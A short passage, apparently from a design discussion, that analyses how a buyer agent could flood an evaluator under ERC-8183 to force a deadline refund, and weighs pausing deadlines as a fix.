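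Some agents may overload a tribunal on purpose, because a delay can decide the case. Under ERC-8183, the buyer gets a refund if the evaluator misses the deadline. A buyer could send an evaluator thousands of small jobs to judge, let the deadline on a large job pass, and keep both the work and the money. Pausing the deadline while a case waits in the queue would remove that incentive, but honest sellers would wait longer for their money.
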